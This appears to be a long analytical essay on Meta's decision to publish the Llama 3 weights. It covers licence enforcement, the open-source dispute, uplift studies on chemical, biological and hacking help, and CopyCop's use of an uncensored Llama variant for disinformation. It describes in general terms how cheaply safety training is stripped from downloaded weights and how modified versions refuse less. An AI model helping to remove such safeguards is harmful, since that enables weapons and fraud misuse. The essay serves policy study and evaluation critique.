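Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* banned many uses, including terrorism, weapons development, military work, espionage, malicious code, fraud, disinformation, spam and fake reviews. It also prohibited users from presenting Llama's output as written by a person. Meta gave an email address for reporting violations, but it could not see what people did with downloaded weights.

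David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, described the weakness of such terms a few months before Llama 3 appeared. "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement," he said in GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. That threat might deter a large company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter an anonymous fraudster or a foreign army. In November 2024, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

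Meta called Llama "open source", which annoyed people who had used that term for decades. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. The organisation objected to Llama 2 on these grounds in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* and made the same objection to Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta also kept its training data private, saying only that it came from a variety of sources. Clegg replied that nobody owned the words "open source", and compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music.

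The Open Source Initiative's objections partly conflicted with those of safety campaigners. To satisfy the Initiative, Meta would have had to drop its bans on weapons and military work, which the campaigners already thought too weak. But the missing training data did matter for safety. Zuckerberg defended Llama by pointing to the good security record of open-source software, which anyone can read and rebuild from its source. Without the training data, nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama.

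### Whether Meta considered keeping the largest model closed

Zuckerberg publicly kept open the option of withholding a model. In September 2023, he said that Meta would need a process for testing the next version and making it safe, and that he hoped to publish it when it was ready. In April 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made, and that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. Meta's announcement that month said that it would release more models in the coming months and that its largest was still in training, but did not explicitly promise to publish that model's weights.

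The claim that Meta had decided to withhold the 405B model came from one anonymous account. On 22 May, a person who posts leaks about AI under the name Jimmy Apples wrote that Meta planned not to open the weights and hoped nobody would notice, according to DailyAI. When a user on X asked LeCun whether this was true, he neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that the model was "still being tuned", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s Llama 3 400 Bn Might not be Open Source*.

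The same account later said that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, had objected to Zuckerberg about the release. By July, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights*, the account was claiming that Meta had apparently decided to publish the weights after all. Nobody could then use publication to disprove the original rumour, since Meta might have changed its mind.

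That November, Moskovitz told Goldman that he did not oppose open models but didn't think it was appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". This makes the story of his objection plausible, but it doesn't show that he raised the objection with Zuckerberg or that Meta ever planned to keep the model closed. The record supports only the weaker claim that Zuckerberg considered withholding some future model and would not promise in April to publish them all.

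### More eyes on the model

Meta's *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), a public letter released with the 405B model on 23 July, gives Zuckerberg's reasons for publishing. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but the free alternative, Linux, became cheaper, safer and more widely used.

He treated accidental and deliberate harm separately. On accidental harm, he argued that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them, as with open-source software. This is a good argument about finding faults. Researchers had already studied the internal workings of GPT-2, and the newsletter Hyperdimensional welcomed the first chance to do the same with a model close to the best available.

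Faults in Llama 3 are harder to repair than faults in Linux. A programmer who finds a hole in Linux can identify the faulty lines and publish a correction. Nobody can do that with the model's 405 billion numbers, so Meta would have to train it further and persuade everyone to switch to the new version. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out, in a review in his AI newsletter titled *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, that people who run Linux want it to be secure because a hole puts their own machines at risk, while someone who uses a model to deceive other people has no such reason to install a safer version.

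On deliberate harm, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to keep watch on those with less. Meta already used AI to remove harmful posts from its social networks. Zvi replied that Meta could do this because it had better tools than its attackers, and that it would lose this advantage by giving them the same ones. Zuckerberg could answer that Meta's greater computing power would preserve the advantage, but he offered no evidence that it would be enough.

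Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. A virus can spread in days, but a treatment can take years to develop. In his podcast interview, Zuckerberg used the example of computer security, where a strong AI could protect a system against a weaker one. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know and said they were something to watch. His argument therefore applies better to spam and hacking than to the threats that most worried his critics.

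He also proposed judging models by whether they enable more harm than a search engine does, since they learn from text already on the internet. This is the marginal-risk test with web search as the baseline. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* found the argument sound for the models of 2024, which mostly repeated information from their training data, but less convincing for future models that could carry out complex plans.

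### Who ends up with the power

Zuckerberg said on the podcast that widely available AI worried him less than an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than anyone else. In July he argued that open models would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. The senators had acknowledged the same danger a year earlier, so Meta and some of its critics agreed on this point.

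Open weights give people some lasting independence. A company that has downloaded Llama keeps it even if Meta changes its prices or policies, and cloud firms that run it have to compete on price. But few people could run the largest model themselves, because at two bytes per parameter its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most developers would have to rent it from one of the 25 companies that had agreed to host it.

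Even fewer developers could build the next such model, since Meta had trained the 405B model on about 16,000 of Nvidia's specialised chips. Nathan Lambert, of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, estimated in late 2024 that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. Developers who no longer depended on OpenAI now depended on Meta to keep publishing its models.

Spreading a technology can also strengthen people who already have too much power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told TIME that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a greater danger to countries with young institutions and little money than to Silicon Valley.

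The fear of monopoly is a good reason to want capable open models, and Zvi did not object to publishing the 70B model. But he complained that Zuckerberg had presented a choice between having open models and having none, when hardly anyone proposed having none. The dispute was about whether there should be an upper limit on what developers publish. A limit that left the 70B model available would have preserved much of the benefit Zuckerberg described.

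### What rivals could get anyway

Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because Chinese spies were good at their work and most technology companies were far from secure enough to stop them. He concluded that a few large companies and America's adversaries would end up with the closed models, while universities and small businesses went without.

Miotti replied that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile states could steal the technology and then proposed to give it to them for free. Lennart Heim, a researcher who thought publishing the 405B model was beneficial, also rejected this part of Zuckerberg's argument, in remarks that Zvi quotes. He argued that a state that steals a model keeps it to itself, whereas a public release also reaches everyone else, including criminals. He also thought theft was preventable, because weights fill hundreds of gigabytes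 and a company is more likely to notice someone copying them than someone leaving with an idea.

Rivals had ways to catch up other than theft. Without them, Zuckerberg's case would be weak, since poor security is a reason to improve security. The French company Mistral released Large 2 on 24 July, one day after Llama 3.1, and put the weights on Hugging Face for research use. Zvi saw clear weaknesses in the model but thought it might be good value for some purposes. In the earlier inequality, T, the time for which withholding a model makes a difference, was very short for anyone content with a slightly weaker model.

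T would have been even shorter if Meta had withheld only the 405B version. Zvi found its abilities not very different from the 70B model's, and one user he quotes thought the improvement was small. OpenAI had faced nearly the same situation with the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

Rivals can also distil a closed model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and so has an interest in the matter, argued in 2026 that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. This supports Zuckerberg's prediction that closed models would not stay out of reach for long. It also shows how publication helps rivals, because Meta had given everyone legal permission to distil the 405B model. Zvi expected distillation to be the model's main use.

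### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's interests. OpenAI and Google would lose income if people could download an equal model for free, but Meta earned its money from advertising. He wrote that Meta could publish Llama without reducing its revenue or its ability to pay for research. He suggested that companies selling closed models lobbied against open ones because open models would reduce both for them.

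Publishing also helped Meta. Outside developers improved Llama at no cost to the company, which Harris called "free labor for Meta". Zuckerberg had resented Apple's control over what Facebook could do on the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. A free model would also put pressure on the prices of companies that had only their models to sell. Hyperdimensional, which supported the release, called this "commoditizing your complements", which means making something cheap because your main business benefits when people have plenty of it.

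The premise was true in 2024, but it explains only why Meta could afford to publish. Unlike the other arguments, it doesn't bear on whether publication was safe. A company that doesn't depend on selling a model may also have less reason to withhold a dangerous one, though some of the harm from misuse would fall on Meta, because much of the spam would appear on Facebook and Instagram.

Business interests can change, too. Meta now offers developers hosted access through its own Model API. Nolan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was citing the risks of far more advanced AI as a reason to be careful about what to publish.

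### The case for holding back

The objections to publishing are more persuasive against a series of models than against Llama 3 alone. The first is that Meta cannot recall published weights. Platformer doubted that the company could build any way to shut down a Llama model that turned out to be dangerous.

Safety training does not solve this problem, because others can remove it cheaply from downloaded weights. Removing it cost $200 for Llama 2, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), and $0.50 for Llama 3 70B, according to Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade. When Patel raised the point, Zuckerberg said that some people would act in bad faith and "try to strip out all the bad stuff". He agreed that this was an issue, then turned to the danger of concentrated power.

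His concession undermined the test he had proposed for withholding a model. He had said Meta should ask whether it could mitigate a harmful behaviour, and gave the example of social media, where the company had learned to detect 18 or 19 categories of abuse. But Meta can detect that abuse because it runs the networks and sees the posts. He also suggested leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, which would be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, but Patel pointed out that a malicious user could add it later.

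A developer therefore has to judge a model correctly before publishing it. Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 could help people with weapons and hacking, but the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with safety training. Zvi thought the model was safe because similar ones had proved safe, but he saw little connection between its safety and Meta's decision to publish it. If a later model were dangerous, he expected that tests like these would probably miss the danger and that Meta would publish the model anyway.

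Each release also makes the next one easier. Developers can use a published model to train others, and competitors feel pressure to match it. If a release causes no obvious harm, people can cite it as a reason to go further. Hyperdimensional made this argument about Llama 3.1, saying that people who had wanted to ban such models now looked "a bit silly" and deserved less trust about future ones. It conceded that they might be right about the next generation. Such arguments could produce the "boiling frog" effect, in which people accept a growing risk because each step is small.

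A defender of Meta can reply that a series of releases also gives warning. If open models are going to cause serious harm, it is better to discover this with a fairly weak one, a point Zvi also made. But the warning helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Meta for a stopping rule in 2023. Zuckerberg's "qualitative change" in April 2024 was the beginning of one, though he never defined the phrase. Zvi read the July letter as a promise to keep publishing until someone prevented it. He wrote that he would have considered the whole release good for the world if Zuckerberg had committed to a reasonable limit, even a distant one.

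### Who thought Llama 3 itself was too dangerous

Few of the best-known critics said that Meta should have kept Llama 3 closed because of what that model could do.

| Critic | Subject | View |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, June 2023 | The first LLaMA | Meta took too few precautions against a foreseeable leak |
| David Evan Harris, January 2024 | Open language models in general | A "dream tool" for disrupting elections |
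| Center for AI Policy, July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta had not shown it to be safe |
| Jeffrey Ladish, July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Irreversible, and possibly attractive to attackers |
| Andrea Miotti, July 2024 | Meta's policy | It neglects basic security |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Acceptable in itself, but a bad precedent |
| Andrew Critch, July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Welcome, but a similar release will one day be irresponsible |
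| Dustin Moskovitz, November 2024 | Later Llama models | Meta should not keep publishing stronger ones |

Harris came closest to predicting serious harm from models of this kind, but he spoke three months before Llama 3 appeared. Ladish asked whether publishing the 405B model was good for the world but did not answer. When another user asked what would be wrong with removing its safety training, he replied, "Idk we'll see". The Center for AI Policy complained about missing evidence, much as OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was not sure GPT-2 was safe.

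The Center's proposed law fell far short of a ban. It would have required a full licence for models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the 405B model, or 38% of that amount, so it would only have had to register the model and run basic tests. According to Zvi, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would not have covered the model.

Some organisations had gone further before Llama 3.1 existed. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reports that the Center for AI Safety, a different group, had proposed rules that would in effect have banned open models much weaker than Llama 3.1. Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the US State Department, had proposed making it a crime to publish the weights of a model like Llama 3.1. These proposals are the closest thing to a claim that Llama 3 was too unsafe to publish, but they covered a whole class of models and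 were not based on tests of this one. A reader of the newsletter replied that such views had always been in the minority, and that most of the safety advocates the reader followed did not expect catastrophe from models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Several critics predicted ordinary misuse. After the 2023 leak, Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks". By July 2024, he had noticed that most known attacks used GPT-4, because attackers usually want the best model. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open model they would prefer, since it was nearly as good and they could train it never to refuse. Zvi also expected spam, phishing and junk content, but he doubted that abusers would pay to run the 405B model when a smaller one would do. He thought the largest effect would be to help America's rivals, especially China, build better models.

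## Meta's tests for weapons and hacking help before release

Zuckerberg had proposed judging a model by whether it enables more harm than a search engine. Meta tried to measure this for Llama 3.1 in two experiments, one on planning chemical and biological attacks and one on hacking. OpenAI reported nothing comparable when it announced GPT-2, so Meta had better evidence for publishing than OpenAI had for withholding. But Meta published its results on 23 July 2024, the same day it released the 405B weights, so outsiders could not examine the results before the decision became irreversible.

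Both experiments measured uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers give people with similar skills the same task, some with the model and the internet and the rest with only the internet. If 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Without the internet-only group, researchers cannot tell whether the model taught people anything they would not have found anyway. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early classroom exercise on biological threats had no such group.

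Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even in a randomized study, people in the control group may use AI without permission, and the developer may update the model partway through.

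### Planning a chemical or biological attack

Meta put people in teams of two and gave each team six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. In some teams neither person had formal training, and in others both had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Someone who downloaded the weights would have had to set up these tools first.

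Specialists scored each plan on four stages, from obtaining materials to delivering the weapon. They judged the plan's scientific accuracy and detail, how well it avoided detection and how likely it was to work. To reduce individual bias, Meta reconciled the specialists' judgements through a structured method called a Delphi process, and then combined the scores for each plan.

Meta found no significant difference between the teams with Llama 3 and those without it. The result was the same when Meta looked separately at the 70B and 405B models, or at chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

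The design was careful, but Meta did not report the number of teams, their average scores or how much the scores differed, all of which readers need to judge the result. It said that a preliminary study had included a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and that its sample was sufficient. It did not say what size of effect the sample could detect. A study large enough to detect a doubling of teams' scores with Llama 3 might easily miss a 20% improvement. Separating the results by model or type of weapon makes small effects even harder to detect, because each comparison includes fewer teams.

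Other studies from that period were small. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists one by the research institute RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither found significant uplift over the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND's participants worked in 15 teams. Each team produced one plan, so the experiment had only 15 results to compare.

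Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, later ran a large planning study. Some participants wrote a plan using only the internet and revised it with a model on the second day. Others had the model throughout or not at all. This let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as a specialist teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, an area Meta had not tested. The results give Meta's conclusion some support, although the study used a different model.

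### Hacking with and without Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's hacking experiment in more detail. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone first spent an hour attacking a practice target on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty, with Llama 3.1 405B as well.

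The researchers recorded how many phases of an attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining greater control of the target, and how long each phase took.

| Group | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Average time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds less |

Meta found no statistically significant difference in completion for either group. No novice completed every phase of a challenge, with or without the model. Some novices said that Llama 3 reduced their mental effort or helped them learn faster. The experts were less impressed, and one said the AI was "as bad as I am" at these challenges.

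Everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so the novices may have improved partly because they had just practised. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the model. Some people were short of time in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have complete records. Wan and colleagues acknowledged all of this. If half the participants had started with Llama 3, practice would have affected both conditions about equally. A criminal who can spend weeks learning to use a model might also gain more from it than the participants could in an hour.

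Meta also tested whether the 70B and 405B models could carry out a simulated ransomware attack without human help. The models could survey the network, but they never broke into the target. Meta's main paper on Llama 3 reports 20 runs of the 70B model and 23 of the 405B. Wan and colleagues report 85 in total, which may include runs of the other companies' models they tested. Wan and colleagues judged the risk low but cautioned that a skilled attacker might get further by fine-tuning the models or connecting them to more sophisticated software, neither of which they had tried.

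A separate test covered phishing, the misuse that critics most expected. Each model tried to deceive victims played by another language model, in 250 simulated conversations. Four people also rated the persuasiveness of a small sample from 1 to 5. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. But OpenAI can cut off a fraudster who uses GPT-4 Turbo, so similar scores don't show that the two models are equally risky.

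### How much help the hacking study could have missed

A result is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result that fails this test is compatible with the model having no effect, but may also be compatible with a large one. A study with few participants, or with participants whose performance varies widely, will miss many real effects.

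The same people worked with and without Llama 3, so the calculation should use the change in each person's score, which removes the lasting differences in skill between people. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the average change has to be at least about

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × s / √n

Here n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their changes, which measures how much the changes vary from person to person. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% standard, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. With 31 novices, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8s / √31, or about half of s.

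Meta did not publish s, but its result puts a minimum on the standard error, s / √n. A change counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error. The novices' 22% improvement was not significant, so the standard error must have been at least 22 / 1.96, or about 11.2%. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was therefore at least 2.8 × 11.2, or about 31%. If Llama 3 helped novices complete 25% more phases, the study would probably have had less than an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

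The range of plausible effects is also wide. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it would run from zero or below to at least 44%. Meta's data are therefore compatible both with no help and with novices completing 44% more phases. These figures assume that Meta used the usual two-sided test on the average number of phases. Wan and colleagues likewise listed as a limitation that the study could detect only large effects.

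Meta's public statement left out most of this caution. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the company wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from the 405B model in hacking or in chemical and biological attacks. The better evidence that the hacking risk was low was that no novice finished a challenge even with the model. Someone who completes 30% more phases but still can't finish an attack is not yet much more dangerous, although a more patient person might build on that progress.

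*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study with 10 participants, argues that formal significance tests make no sense for this kind of research. It recommends describing how a model changes people's behaviour, since regulators and designers are not currently making a single yes-or-no decision. These descriptions are useful in a small study, and the hacking volunteers' comments were often more informative than their scores. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights does face a yes-or-no decision, and it can't undo publication, so it needs an estimate of how much help the model might give, including the largest amount the data can't rule out.

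Developers still draw firm conclusions from very small trials. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one conducted before the release of Beam, a new language model. A small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Beam's developers acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, yet they concluded that neither model gave novices material help. Comparing two models cannot establish this, because both might help equally. The developers would need a comparison group with only the internet, or evidence that all the plans were too poor to matter.

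### Which version of Llama 3 Meta tested

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with safety training. It saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help develop biological weapons once someone had removed that training. It wrote that Meta had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

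Safety training could make a model look less useful to an attacker than it is, because test participants might give up after a refusal or waste time rewording their questions. Attackers could also train the model further on specialist material, so even a test without refusals might underestimate what they could do.

The objection does not apply to the phishing test, because Meta used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that refusals would not affect the scores. Meta did not say whether participants in the hacking trial and the weapons exercise had such a version. Wan and colleagues describe the hacking results as "without guardrail mitigations", but they use "guardrails" to mean separate programs that filter requests and answers, and a model without those filters can still have its safety training. In the one exchange they reproduce from the hacking trial, Llama 3 lists weaknesses in a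 type of printer, so it did not refuse everything. The objection is therefore strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where refusals seem more likely and the possible harm is greatest.

Meta does not appear to have replied directly. Its closest answer is in a later policy, the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where it wrote that its risk assessments typically use a version of the model from before it adds safety measures. Meta accepted the principle behind the objection but did not say what it had done in 2024.

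Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested a version it had deliberately made more dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this version did not reach the level of biological, chemical or hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High". OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that earlier reports on open models, including Meta's on Llama 3, had a "key flaw" because they studied only the released version.

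Nobody knows how much a different version would have changed Meta's results. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 405B and two hosted models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus when asked. They argued that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by working beside an expert. Their example of what a determined person can do was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb.

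Their dialogues are evidence that Llama 3 could provide more dangerous information than Meta's reassuring summary might suggest. But they had no control group, so they could not show how much the model added to what people could find online. They also did not test whether a novice could carry out the instructions.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work did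 not know who had used a model.

The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the trial, the companies had switched off their safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. This removed one limitation of an ordinary hosted model, but it did not remove the models' safety training.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) did so, compared with five people without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. People with the models did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further in most of the procedures, even when they did not complete them.

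The low completion rates made the trial less able to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had designed it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%. The trial could therefore have missed an effect that matters for public safety.

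After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave some help, but they are unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely. This estimate is more useful than "no significant difference" because it gives a probable upper limit.

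The trial also gave mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. Experts expected novices to struggle with the practical skills needed to grow cells, yet more than half the people with only the internet managed it. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn more from instructions than safety assessments assume. But hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written answers did not.

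Models helped much more with tasks that people could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If this was also true of Llama 3, safety training may have affected Meta's results less than the Center for AI Policy feared.

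These later studies make it unlikely that Llama 3, as Meta released it, greatly increased a novice's ability to make a biological weapon. The models in the laboratory trial were a year newer and more capable, and they gave at most modest help with the practical work, so Llama 3 would probably have given less. This inference is less certain for people with scientific training, or for someone who fine-tuned Llama 3 on specialist material or connected it to better tools. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

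Zhang's result also raises the question of why Meta's weapons exercise did not detect much help from Llama 3. Writing a plan is closer to computer work than to laboratory work, so a language model should help most there. Llama 3 may have been too weak in 2024 to make much difference, or Meta's study may have been too small to detect the difference it made. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the number of teams and their scores. The laboratory trial appeared 19 months after Meta released the 405B weights, so Meta could not have relied on it.

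## Recorded misuse of Llama 3

The best-documented misuse of Llama 3 is by CopyCop, a Russian influence operation that publishes fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future counted at least 300 sites that the network had set up that year. It judged that the network was probably writing articles with altered versions of Llama-3-8B, the smaller of the two models Meta published in April 2024. Recorded Future sells intelligence about security threats, so it gains from such discoveries. But Clemson University, Microsoft and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news online, have also linked the network to the same operator.

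### CopyCop before Llama 3

That operator is John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016. In March 2024 he said he owned several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. By October he denied running them at all.

The network was already using language models on a large scale before Meta released Llama 3. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified 12 connected sites and more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting Dougan's best-known site, DC Weekly. Each site seemed to upload articles automatically every hour. The operators took real stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and had a model translate and slant them. They carelessly left their prompt, which asked for a conservative stance against President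 Macron's liberal policies, in more than 90 articles on one site. From this and other traces, Recorded Future judged that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

People wrote most of the articles that attracted readers. In April 2024 a site called the London Crier falsely reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought King Charles's former home for £20 million. One post sharing the story received more than 250,000 views in a day. The machine-written articles helped the sites look like working news outlets, so that a planted story would seem more credible.

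### Who paid for the server

In the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems, and somebody blocked one of his web addresses. Belton (2024) reported in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* that Dougan then asked a Moscow institute, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for money to build a powerful server that would generate its own content. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted from the Washington Post, drew on more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had been paying Dougan since 2022, and some of the payments came after the trouble began. The new server started running that summer.

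Dougan said the documents must be fabricated. But in December 2024 the US government sanctioned the institute and gave a similar account. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the GRU helped pay for the AI server, at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment where the server stood. The institute had built its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked it. The Treasury did not describe its evidence, so it may have relied on some of the same documents.

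Neither the article nor the Treasury named the model on the server. The link to Llama 3 depends on Recorded Future's September 2025 report.

### How Recorded Future identified the model

Recorded Future had four main clues that the network was running a downloaded model:

- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune Western models, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
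- In March 2025, a web address tied to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program people use to talk to models on their own servers.
- Dougan told French television that he hosted his own models. The footage showed a script for Ollama, another program for running downloaded models.
- An article from February 2025 still contained a note from the model, which gave January 2023 as the date when its knowledge ended.

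Together these are good evidence that Dougan ran his own model, and Recorded Future rated that conclusion "very likely". The main evidence that it was a Llama model is his own remark. He is a professional propagandist, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, since he was complaining that Western models were biased.

The case for the exact version is weaker. Recorded Future looked for a model with a similar knowledge cutoff to the one in the article and chose one with a cutoff of March 2023, two months later. Models often give the wrong cutoff when asked. Recorded Future then picked the two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi Uncensored, which outside developers had modified to refuse fewer requests. These are reasonable guesses because they are popular, but Dougan could have chosen a less popular version or made his own. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama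 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. Both candidates have "Llama 3" in their names, so the April 2024 release seems more likely.

The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). The entry summarises an article about the network, so it adds no independent confirmation.

### How many people the sites reached

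Most of the 300 sites did very little. Recorded Future examined 35 that were aimed at Americans and found that only six had carried one of the network's original false stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, perhaps to build a history before the network needed them.

Recorded Future judged that some of the false stories routinely reached the third and fourth levels of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. At the third level a story has spread across several social networks, and at the fourth it has reached the mainstream media. A few had reached the fifth, where prominent people repeat the claim. But CopyCop had also reached the fifth level without Llama 3. Several senior Republicans had cited one of its early stories, which falsely claimed that Zelensky bought two yachts with American aid.

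NewsGuard's figures allow a rough comparison of the network's reach before and after the new server. Its researcher McKenzie Sadeghi counted 37.7 million views by May 2024 and 64 million by October, which the Post presented as dramatic growth. The second figure is a running total from September 2023, and the first appears to be one too. If so, the network gained between 4 and 5 million views a month up to May and a little over 5 million a month afterwards. That is a modest increase for the last months of a presidential campaign, when more people than usual were reading about politics.

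It is also unclear how many of those views Llama 3 helped to win. The most successful stories relied on forged documents, deepfake videos and actors posing as whistleblowers. The sites used the model mainly to rewrite ordinary news, though they sometimes used it on propaganda too. In June 2025, one site published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack planned on Ukraine, which ended with a model-generated note saying that the rewrite aimed to give a clear summary. Two other Russian networks then spread the story.

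### What CopyCop gained by leaving OpenAI

The network's own history provides one baseline for judging Llama 3's marginal risk, because it had done nearly the same work with OpenAI's models.

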